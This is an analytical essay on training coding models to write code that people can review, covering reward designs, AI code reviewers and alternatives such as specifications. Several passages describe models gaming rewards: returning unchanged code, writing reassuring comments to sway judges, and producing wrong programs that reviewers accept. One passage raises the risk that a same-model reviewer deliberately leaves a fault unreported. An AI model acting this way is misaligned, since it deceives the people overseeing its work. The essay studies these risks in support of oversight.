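S = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × Dₘ/Dₕ)

Dₘ is roughly the number of characters the model changed times the number of lines it changed, and Dₕ is the same product for the human developer's edit. A successful edit the same size as the developer's therefore earns about 0.75.

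The trained model's edits were about half the size of the original model's. The share that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1% on code by Qwen3.5 and also rose on code by three other models, but it fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on functions that Olmo3 had written itself.

The trained model also returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases. The reward formula likely explains this. If the unchanged function still builds and passes all its old tests, E is 0.6 and S is almost 1, so the reward is about 0.6. A fully correct edit that changes twice as many characters and lines as the developer's earns only about 0.43. An unchanged function often failed to build because the code around it had already changed, but returning it can still be the better choice when the correct edit is uncertain. The model also tended to miss small requested changes, such as replacing an old name with a new one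 everywhere it occurred.

### Rewards for code quality

Edit size doesn't measure whether the code is clear. Static checkers are programs that examine code without running it, looking for likely mistakes, unused variables, poor style and excessive complexity. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used one of these, Pylint, to compute a reward. Pylint rates Python code out of 10, and the reward was that rating divided by 10.

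They trained four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 difficult problems. Each model trained separately with five different rewards, including Pylint's score alone and the share of tests passed. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
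| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

The Pylint reward didn't consistently harm correctness, even though Pylint never runs the code. The differences are small: Qwen2.5-Coder's three-point drop is only five problems. On another benchmark, MBPP, the Pylint reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 82.5% to 86.2%. Using a static checker is also faster, since running tests roughly doubled training time for the first two models in the table.

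But Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure whether the code became more readable or maintainable, so the study shows only that a model can learn from a quality score without losing accuracy. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) also found that a model with a code-quality reward did at least as well on correctness as a comparison model without one.

#### Steering a model without retraining it

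Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, adjusted models as they ran, without changing their training. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, one list after each layer. The researchers compared these numbers for readable and less readable versions of the same program, found the direction in which they differed, and shifted the model's numbers in that direction as it ran. They did this separately for more comments, better names and lower cyclomatic complexity, keeping the three directions at right angles so that a shift in one would interfere less with the others.

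Stronger pushes reduced correctness more. At the settings that Gao and colleagues recommend, correctness fell by 0.28% to 0.95% for three models with 13 to 14 billion parameters. In this test, the models had to pick the correct program out of four rather than write one.

The readability results are also indirect. Gao and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program had good naming conventions, and measured how likely the models were to produce the readable version of a program, without involving human readers. One example of well-commented code is a single line that reverses the words in a sentence, with a comment saying it splits the sentence, reverses the words and joins them again. The comment raises the comment count but would hardly help a Python programmer.

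A low cyclomatic complexity score can also be misleading. The shop's dense expression for three shipping charges scores 1 because it has no `if` statements or loops, while the much clearer version with two `if` statements scores 3.

#### Whether the gains last on other measures

A model can improve on the score it was trained for without improving on anything else. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-generated code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. The review also found that models exploit single automatic scores. Some produced fixes that satisfied a static checker but not human reviewers, and some models trained by reinforcement learning produced trivial code.

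Kadam then reran ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls, and compared them with a simple alternative. The alternative generated several solutions and chose the best with a ranking that relied heavily on a static checker. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, beat the alternative only on the number of problems the checker reported. The same was true of a loop that fed those problems back to the model, and an AI judge rated its code lower on every model.

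In a larger comparison of 66 techniques on one model, 51 did better on their target than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat choosing among several attempts, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. AI companies might therefore get much of the benefit by generating several solutions and choosing well, without changing the model. But choosing also relies on a score, and static scores are only weakly related to whether later changes succeed.

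#### Rubrics in training

A rubric can cover qualities that a static checker misses. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source project for training agents, used a language model to score attempts on seven criteria during reinforcement learning. One criterion, with a weight of 0.15, is whether the patch is minimal, addresses the root cause and stays within files that the agent has read. The other six, with a total weight of 0.85, concern how well the agent tested its own work.

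The reported scores rose during training, but they came from the same kind of judge that set the reward, so they aren't independent evidence that the patches got better. The rubric's weights also give the agent little incentive to keep patches small. An agent that tested its work perfectly but submitted a sprawling patch would still score 0.85.

The training experiments by Zhu, Zhong, Ouyang and their colleagues all used small open models. Leading models might exploit the same rewards more skilfully, or they might need less correction, especially if they have already had similar training.

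### Four candidate rewards

A company that wanted its models to write reviewable code could add any of several measures to the test result. They differ greatly in cost, and a model could score well on each of them with code that is no easier to check:

| Reward | Main cost | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer lines | Almost none | Dense expressions, missing validation, no new tests |
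| Narrower diff | A limit or reference patch for each task | Unfinished work, patched symptoms, copied code |
| Rubric scored by a model | Writing the rubric and running the judge | Reassuring comments, superficial tidiness |
| Measured reviewer accuracy | Many hours of skilled work | Obvious faults, stylistic signals, reviewers' blind spots |

#### Fewer lines

Suppose a model's reward is 1 for passing the tests, minus 0.01 for each added line. The shop's three-charge rule then scores 0.99 as one dense expression and 0.95 as five clear lines. Penalizing tokens instead of lines would remove this particular incentive to write dense code, because the expression has 21 tokens and the five-line version has 16.

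A penalty on either count can discourage useful code. Thirty lines of new tests would lower the agent's reward by 0.3. If the grader uses its own hidden tests, the agent would get nothing in return, even if the new tests would catch bugs that the existing ones miss. A company could leave tests out of the count, but the agent could still raise its reward by deleting validation that no test covers, such as a check that rejects negative order totals.

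Some of that validation is unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs with very large excess edits and found that 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks. But changing validation can also cause problems later, as in the CodeThread experiment, and a line count doesn't distinguish useless checks from necessary ones.

#### Narrower diffs

Someone has to choose a sensible figure for each task to set scope limits like those in FrontierCode. Using a developer's patch as the standard takes less work, but as Goel and colleagues point out, it penalises valid alternatives. Zhu and colleagues checked 100 repairs with large excess edits and found that about 18% of the cases they could settle were valid alternative fixes.

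Small diffs can also make a codebase worse over time. Suppose the free-shipping threshold of 50 appears in a dozen files and the shop raises it to 60. Editing every copy changes twelve lines. Moving the threshold to one shared place changes at least thirteen, but it makes the next update much easier. A reward for the smallest diff would favour editing the copies. Agents tested on SlopCodeBench already tend to add to old code without reorganising it, and this reward would encourage them to keep doing so.

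#### Rubrics scored by a model

A judge that reads the whole change could recognise that the shared threshold is better. Good rubrics take a lot of effort if maintainers write them, as they did for FrontierCode. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that takes less human effort, in which an agent explores the codebase as it was before the change and writes yes-or-no criteria for the task. Some criteria concern which files a patch edits and how localised the edits are. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets.

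Automatic rubrics can be wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has a category for spurious criteria, which mark down an acceptable patch without good reason. A model trained on such a criterion would learn to write code one particular way for no benefit to the reviewer.

Judges are also open to persuasion. A comment such as "handles all edge cases safely" is easy to write and might raise the agent's score whether or not it is true. Kadam notes that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, which could push an agent towards more explanation and more code. Hiding comments from the judge would remove some of this effect, but training would then no longer reward useful comments. Li, Treude and Turel found that comments influence people too, so a model that learned to reassure the judge might also reassure human reviewers.

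#### Measured reviewer accuracy

The most direct reward would be based on whether people judge the code correctly in a fixed time. Doing this for every attempt would take far too many hours of human review. Kirchner and colleagues' main human experiment needed at most 200 hours of judging, because each solution took no more than 45 seconds. Zhu and colleagues' training run made 16 attempts at each of 4,141 problems, or about 66,000 repairs in one pass. Reviewing each repair for ten minutes, the time allowed to students in Wen and colleagues' study, would take about 11,000 hours.

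A company could collect fewer human judgments and train a model to predict them, or use a small verifier as in the prover-verifier game. Either would be cheaper, but the coding model could learn to exploit the substitute's mistakes.

The exact definition of the reward also matters. A model rewarded whenever reviewers approve its code can learn to mislead them, as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. If the reward instead depends on reviewers correctly judging whether the code works, the model gains from making its wrong programs obviously wrong. Reviewers can easily judge a program that crashes at once, but judging it correctly doesn't show how easily they would find a subtle fault.

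Requiring the code to also pass the tests would remove the reward for obvious failures, but reviewers would then see mostly correct programs and could do well by approving everything. The sneaky role prevents this by supplying wrong programs that look right. They have to resemble the helpful programs, or reviewers may learn to recognise their style, as the verifier probably did under the correctness-first reward.

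Using reviewer accuracy to test rewards that are easier to compute takes less reviewing time than using it as a reward. A company could train one model with a penalty on diff size and another without it, then compare how many planted faults reviewers find in each model's code. With 350 review attempts per model at ten minutes each, the comparison would take about 117 hours of reviewing.

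## The argument for making reviewable code a training target

Reviewable code is code small and clear enough for people to check properly in the time they have. Companies can reward models for more than passing tests, but whether they should train them to write reviewable code depends partly on how much people need to read code.

Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, argues for training models to write reviewable code. She points out that it is easier to reward code for passing tests or getting a high preference score than for being easy for people to understand and build on. She also argues that understandable code will matter even when AI systems are far better programmers than people, because some people will still need to be able to verify what those systems produce and step in when necessary.

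Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue more broadly that researchers should judge agents by how well people can work with them, including how often people judge an agent's output correctly. They warn that if researchers train agents only to work alone, "Better collaborators will not emerge for free".

Others think readable code isn't worth protecting. *lets say farewell to human readable code*, an essay by a computer science teacher, treats it as a passing stage and compares today's coding tools to engines bolted onto horse-drawn carriages. *The Art of Shipping Slopware* argues that human labour costs so much more than AI labour that companies should ship AI-written software whenever it can do the job. In *Genie Tarpit*, Beck lists three options, which are better training code, better prompts and letting models develop a style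 people can't understand, but he says nobody knows the solution.

The case for training has five premises:

1. To use AI-written code safely, people have to check it, partly by reading it.
2. The amount of code people can read grows far more slowly than the amount AI writes.
3. Rewards based only on tests don't favour reviewable code.
4. Developers can measure reviewability well enough to reward it.
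5. Training for reviewability adds more to oversight than it takes from capability, and nothing cheaper does the same job.

If all five are true, a company that wants people to keep overseeing AI-written code should train its models for reviewability. But a critic can accept that there is a problem and still prefer a different solution.

### Checking code without reading it

Some teams already build software that nobody could read in full. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a product with about a million lines of code that agents wrote. The engineers designed the agents' environment, specified what they wanted and built feedback loops to keep the work reliable.

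Programmers have stopped reading code before. As Ferris and Bonilla note in their study of a healthcare platform, programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Languages such as FORTRAN later let them write more readable code, which a compiler translated into machine instructions. Checking every instruction became impractical, so engineers checked the compiler instead, using mathematical proofs and standard sets of tests. Ferris and Bonilla also point out that the comparison with AI agents is imperfect, because a compiler translates exact instructions, whereas an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change the tests that check its work.

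#### Specifications and proofs

People could instead write an executable specification, which describes exactly what the program should do in statements that a computer can run as tests, such as "an order of 50 ships free". *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that teams should rely on such specifications first and use AI reviewers only for what specifications can't express, such as poor structure. In its small experiments, executable specifications caught every planted bug, but this was an easy test because whoever wrote the specifications already knew where the bugs were.

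A formal proof covers more than any set of tests. If the shop specified that shipping costs 0 for every total of at least 50 and 5 for every smaller total, a proof would cover every possible order. Nobody could prove the tangled function correct, because it charges shipping on orders of 1,000 or more.

But this specification leaves unclear whether "total" means the price before or after a voucher. A program could satisfy it while charging for shipping on goods worth 60 because the customer redeemed a voucher for 20. The specification also allows the program to write customers' addresses to a public log. Someone still has to check that it matches what the shop meant and leaves out nothing important.

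Reading a specification instead of the code is a good trade when the specification is much shorter than the program. It is less attractive when many requirements, such as how much speed to give up for security, only become clear during the work. If an agent drafts the specification, that text has to be reviewable too. Specifications therefore support a weaker form of the first premise, that people have to read something, though not necessarily the code.

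Another substitute for reading the code is to run the program and fix whatever goes wrong, but this corrects only the errors that people notice. Suppose a safety team tests a new training method and a bug in the scoring code exaggerates the benefit. The automated tests pass because they check only that data moves through the program correctly. The team also has less reason to search for a bug than if the method had looked bad.

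#### An operator who could not read the code

The healthcare platform shows how much someone can do without reading code. Its operator, who had no formal software training, approved or revised each plan before an agent carried it out. Each change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the development conversation. She tried the result on a private test site, and nothing reached the live platform without her approval. The agents had no access to live data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any of them the others' answers.

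This gave her real control. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with four outside security references, the checks covered 69 of 84 items. But the checks caused problems. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it.

Each monitor or reviewing agent the operator added was one more thing for her to judge, because she had to know what it had observed and what conclusions its result could support. The study can't show that her methods were an adequate substitute for reading the code, but it is good evidence against the claim that someone who can't read code can't oversee it at all.

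#### Reading only the risky changes

Teams can also read some changes and skip others. Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues for "review by exception" in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. She wants teams to discuss designs before anyone implements them, work in pairs and automate routine checks. People would then review only the changes that need their judgment, such as a new architecture, code that crosses a security boundary, or a change to an unfamiliar part of a critical system. She also objects to having an AI agent play the human reviewer so that a company can keep its old process.

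Laycock was replying to Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026). Houck worries about what teams would lose without review, which catches faults, teaches junior engineers and spreads knowledge of the codebase. According to Houck, developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, but they don't want AI to merge changes or take final responsibility for them. Laycock thinks that working together earlier teaches people more than reading finished code. Neither view about teaching settles whether someone needs to read a risky change.

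Meta's RADAR system is an example of selective review. By default, a change written by a person can skip human review before merging only if its predicted risk is among the lowest 5%. For AI-generated changes, the limit is usually 20%, or 50% for approved automated tasks with a strong safety record. An AI reviewer then must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. According to Adams and colleagues, changes that take a lot of effort to review fail this step. Simpler code could therefore help even under selective review, because more of it could skip human review.

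Selective review also leaves people with the changes that are hardest to judge, where clarity helps most. But it weakens the argument for training in another way. If people read only a tenth of all changes, a model that gives up some accuracy for clarity does so on every change, while the clarity helps reviewers on only a tenth of them. A company could limit the loss of accuracy by rewarding clarity mainly on high-risk code. But it can't always tell in advance which code that is, since an engineer dealing with an outage may need to understand a file that nobody thought was risky.

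### AI reviewers as extra capacity

Few people dispute that human reading capacity grows slowly. ezyang (2026) says in *Read Less, Steer More* that there were never enough code reviewers, even before AI. The stronger objection is that people no longer have to do all the reading.

OpenAI has trained a version of its Codex model specifically to review code. The company accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For example, OpenAI says engineers at Datadog, a software company that used Codex, often ignored earlier review tools because the suggestions were shallow or noisy.

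Trębacz gives a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Suppose catching a fault early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 20% chance of being right has an expected value of 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should leave it out. At 50%, the expected value is 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes.

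If a fault would waste 100 hours, the formula favours posting the comment whenever its chance of being right is above about 0.25%, even though this lowers precision. A reviewer that is ideal for everyday bugs may therefore report too few problems for oversight, where a single rare fault can matter more than hundreds of small ones. Users can adjust this by instructing OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical problems or as many as possible.

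The reviewer also needs more than the diff. The shop's voucher fault, for example, doesn't show in either file alone. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for review improved the results further.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Inside the company it reviewed every pull request, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. A change doesn't prove the comment was right, especially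 since authors often used Codex to make it. OpenAI also saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, but it gives no figure.

OpenAI has since let teams write their own review rules for Codex. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reports that the number of pull requests OpenAI handles each week had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025. In one example, an agent renames a message to tidy it up, without knowing that another program listens for the old name. The diff looks harmless but breaks the other program. On a set of tests with known rule violations, Codex found 98% of the required problems when it had the written rules and 58.3% without them. This suggests that it missed many of the problems because it lacked knowledge, rather than because it couldn't follow the code. OpenAI still describes it as an additional reviewer.

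Anthropic puts more weight on thoroughness. Its Code Review system sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel and checks their findings to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the team plotted the number of bugs found against the thoroughness of the review and chose the most thorough version. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may not mark every false alarm. Anthropic leaves the approval of changes to people.

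Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI reviewers may find long changes harder to check. The system reported an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That works out to fewer than 7.5 problems per thousand lines in the long changes and more than 10 in the short ones. The system may miss more problems in long changes, or those changes may contain more routine code.

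### How far to trust an AI reviewer

AI reviewers can be very good at finding faults in small, self-contained pieces of code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. But they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, so with some models, people would have to sort through many false alarms.

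A second reviewer adds most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, only about 4 faults will get past both. If the second reviewer misses 15 of the first one's 20, 15 will get through. Faults get through in the same way when an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots.

The same underlying model commonly both writes and reviews code, as in OpenAI's system. When Trębacz and colleagues tested that system's reviewer on faults people had already confirmed, it consistently found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's. They monitor whether the model is learning to get around its own checks, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

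*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that 248,641 agent-written pull requests, or 8.8% of those it identified, had an AI review. When AI reviewed the work of GitHub's Copilot agent, the reviewer was also Copilot in 95.7% of cases. Claude Code reviewed its own work in 0.5% of the equivalent cases, though a different product may still run the same model.

Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched about a third of the time.

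In Song's own experiment, a review by the model that wrote the material and a review by another model together found 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The raw output of the same-model reviews is also missing, which makes the comparison less reliable.

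*The Specification as Quality Gate* found a similar pattern with bugs that only a specialist would recognise. In one function, the programmer had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this in all five attempts, while Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed it every time. Claude defended the swapped values as the official rule. All four reviewers, two of which ran Claude models, missed a bug in a medical billing rule in every attempt. Five bugs are too few to show how often this happens, but the experiment shows that several reviewers can all miss the same bug.

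The choice of reviewer can also matter more than whether it shares the author's blind spots. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer could rewrite the program but couldn't run it:

| Author | Without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
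|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably by reviewing them, but when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, and in practice tests would catch many of the broken programs.

AI reviewers also improve with each model generation. In spring 2026, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions. The change that introduced the bug had passed the tests and several human and automated reviews. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

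AI review therefore weakens the second premise but doesn't remove it. In Newman and colleagues' survey at Microsoft, most developers said AI had improved their reviews, but those who said keeping up had become harder far outnumbered those who said it had become easier. Someone also has to find faults without relying on the AI reviewer to learn what it misses. People can do this on a sample of changes, but only if they can understand the code. These independent checks matter most if a model might hide a fault on purpose, because a second copy of the model reviewing the code might deliberately leave it unreported.

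### Pressure from customers and benchmarks

The third premise is true almost by definition, because a reward that depends only on tests is the same for clear code and tangled code if both pass. The serious objection is that companies don't rely on tests alone. Customers complain about messy code, and benchmarks now include maintainers' requirements. The best score on FrontierCode's hardest tasks more than doubled when Claude Fable 5 came out, which suggests that companies are already improving more than test results.

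Training on longer tasks could add to this pressure, because a model that has to extend its own program for weeks would benefit from writing code that is easy to change. But code that is easier for the model to change isn't necessarily easier for a person to read. The pressure might also be weak, since Trivedi and Schmitt found that agents cope well with messy code.

Customers' interests only partly overlap with the needs of oversight. A customer who never reads the code won't pay for clarity, and one who follows the advice in *The Art of Shipping Slopware* has no reason to. Customers also notice that a product is slow or unreliable before they notice that their staff no longer understand it. When a fault in a bank's software exposes its clients' data, much of the harm falls on the clients, who had no say in which coding agent the bank used. Similarly, AI companies gain from working faster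 on the code that trains their own models, while others share the risk if nobody understands the result.

So the argument needs the stronger premise that all the existing pressures together produce too little reviewable code. The evidence for this is mixed. Goel and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's pass rate and how much of its code was needed, so better test results don't automatically come with less unneeded code. But several recent Claude models left little unneeded code, which could mean that ordinary competition is enough to solve at least that part of the problem.

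Wang and colleagues compare training for reviewable code to the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI added human preferences to the training objective and the model became far better at conversation. This supports their view that models improve at what companies train them to do. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training with a reward meant to imitate human approval also led the model to write wrong programs that people accepted more readily.

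Waiting also has a downside. Companies train new models partly on public code, and AI writes a growing share of it. If much of that code is needlessly hard to read, later models may learn the style even before any reward-based training.

### Code that only looks clear

The main objection to the fourth premise is that models learn to exploit automatic scores. A model rewarded for clear names can improve the names and leave the logic tangled. Reviewers who trust the names may then accept wrong code more easily than before.

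Wang and colleagues are optimistic about measurement, noting that scores such as cyclomatic and cognitive complexity take little compute to calculate. But these scores are poor indicators of whether people understand code correctly, so they only weakly support the premise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on experience with rewards for coding agents, describes trade-offs between the qualities developers want in a reward. For web interfaces, it identifies the gap between automatic scores and what people perceive as a problem that remains open.

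AI judges have their own weaknesses. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a study by Moon and colleagues in which surface features of code affected whether models judged it correct. It also cites Tong and Zhang, who found that a judge was too strict partly because it demanded unnecessary error handling. Using such a judge as a reward could train a model to add the unnecessary checks that the company training it wanted to remove.

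OpenAI keeps the reviewer it uses in training separate from the one it offers to developers. False alarms do little harm in training, so the training reviewer can be oversensitive, and it can use extra information about what the task requires. Trębacz warns that a model optimised too strongly for its reviewer's approval may learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make later review harder. Keeping the two reviewers separate also gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing these habits, because the developers' reviewer didn't shape the code.

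The best reply to the objection is to keep comparing the clarity score used as the reward with the number of planted faults that reviewers find. If the score rises and the number doesn't, the model is learning to write code that looks clear but isn't easier to review, and the company should change the reward or stop training on it.

The premise is therefore plausible only for a company that keeps checking its reward in this way. Kirchner and colleagues' evidence that people benefit comes from school mathematics, and nobody appears to have repeated their test with code. In the meantime, it is safer to use measures that ignore appearance, such as Goel and colleagues' test of whether each block is needed. Comments and names can't affect its result, though it would also penalise a useful safety check that no test covers.

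### Cheaper ways to get the same benefit

Training has to work better than the alternatives, as well as better than doing nothing. Let f be the share of changes with a serious fault and r the share of those faults that reviewers catch. The share of changes merged with a serious fault is then f × (1 − r). If f is 10% and r is 60%, 4% of changes are merged with a serious fault.

Suppose training for reviewability raises r, the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch, to 70% but makes the model less accurate. Fewer faulty changes will still get past review as long as f, the share of changes that are faulty, stays below about 13.3%, since 13.3% × 0.3 is 4%, the rate without this training. The model could make a third more faulty changes before the training did more harm than good. If r rises only to 62%, the limit for f is about 10.5%, so even a small loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit.

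Suppose that a simple instruction in the prompt raises r to 68% without reducing accuracy. The share merged with a fault falls to 3.2%, and training has to bring it below that figure instead of below 4%. Training that raises r to 70% is then worthwhile only if f stays below about 10.7%. The better the simple methods work, the less accuracy a company can give up in training. The calculation treats all serious faults alike, so a company that worries mainly about deliberate sabotage should measure r on that kind of fault.

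Nobody has measured r for any of these methods with human reviewers, so the results could support either side. The loss of accuracy also varies. The legibility tax was large in the original mathematics experiment, but Zhu and colleagues' reward for small edits did not reduce their model's accuracy.

Prompts are the easiest alternative to training. On SlopCodeBench they made the code tidier, but it still tended to deteriorate over time, and the solve rate fell. Prompts can also have unexpected effects. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100. The instruction limited the model's prose, not its code, and weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A company can undo a bad prompt in a day, but it is much harder to undo a behavior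 that a model has learned in training.

Conventions that tools enforce are another option. Winninger argues that the methods companies have long used to manage large engineering teams, such as access controls and strict coding rules, also work for agents. In Winninger's small experiment, these methods helped an AI reviewer find more flaws. But someone has to set up the rules for each project, and the projects that most need them may be the least likely to have them. The main advantage of training over both prompts and conventions is that it would change what the agent does for everyone, including users who have never thought about reviewability.

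A rewriting step would avoid much of the loss in accuracy, and a company could use it only for the risky changes that people will read. The company would still have to show that the rewritten code behaves the same way as the original, and it would probably need to train the rewriting model for reviewability. In that case, reviewability would still be a training target, but for a second model.

Wang and colleagues think agents should present whatever evidence makes a particular result easy to check, instead of always offering a diff or a set of unit tests. For a program that cleans data, this might be a short summary of each step, including how it handles missing values. For a web page, it might be a preview.

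An agent's summary of its code is no more independent than tests the agent wrote. If the agent believes that its program drops incomplete records when it actually replaces them with zeros, the summary will probably contain the same mistake. A preview of a web page is better evidence because it comes from running the code, but it won't reveal that the page also sends visitors' details to another company. Such evidence can replace reading the code when the only question is whether the visible result is right. Someone or something still has to examine the code to find unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
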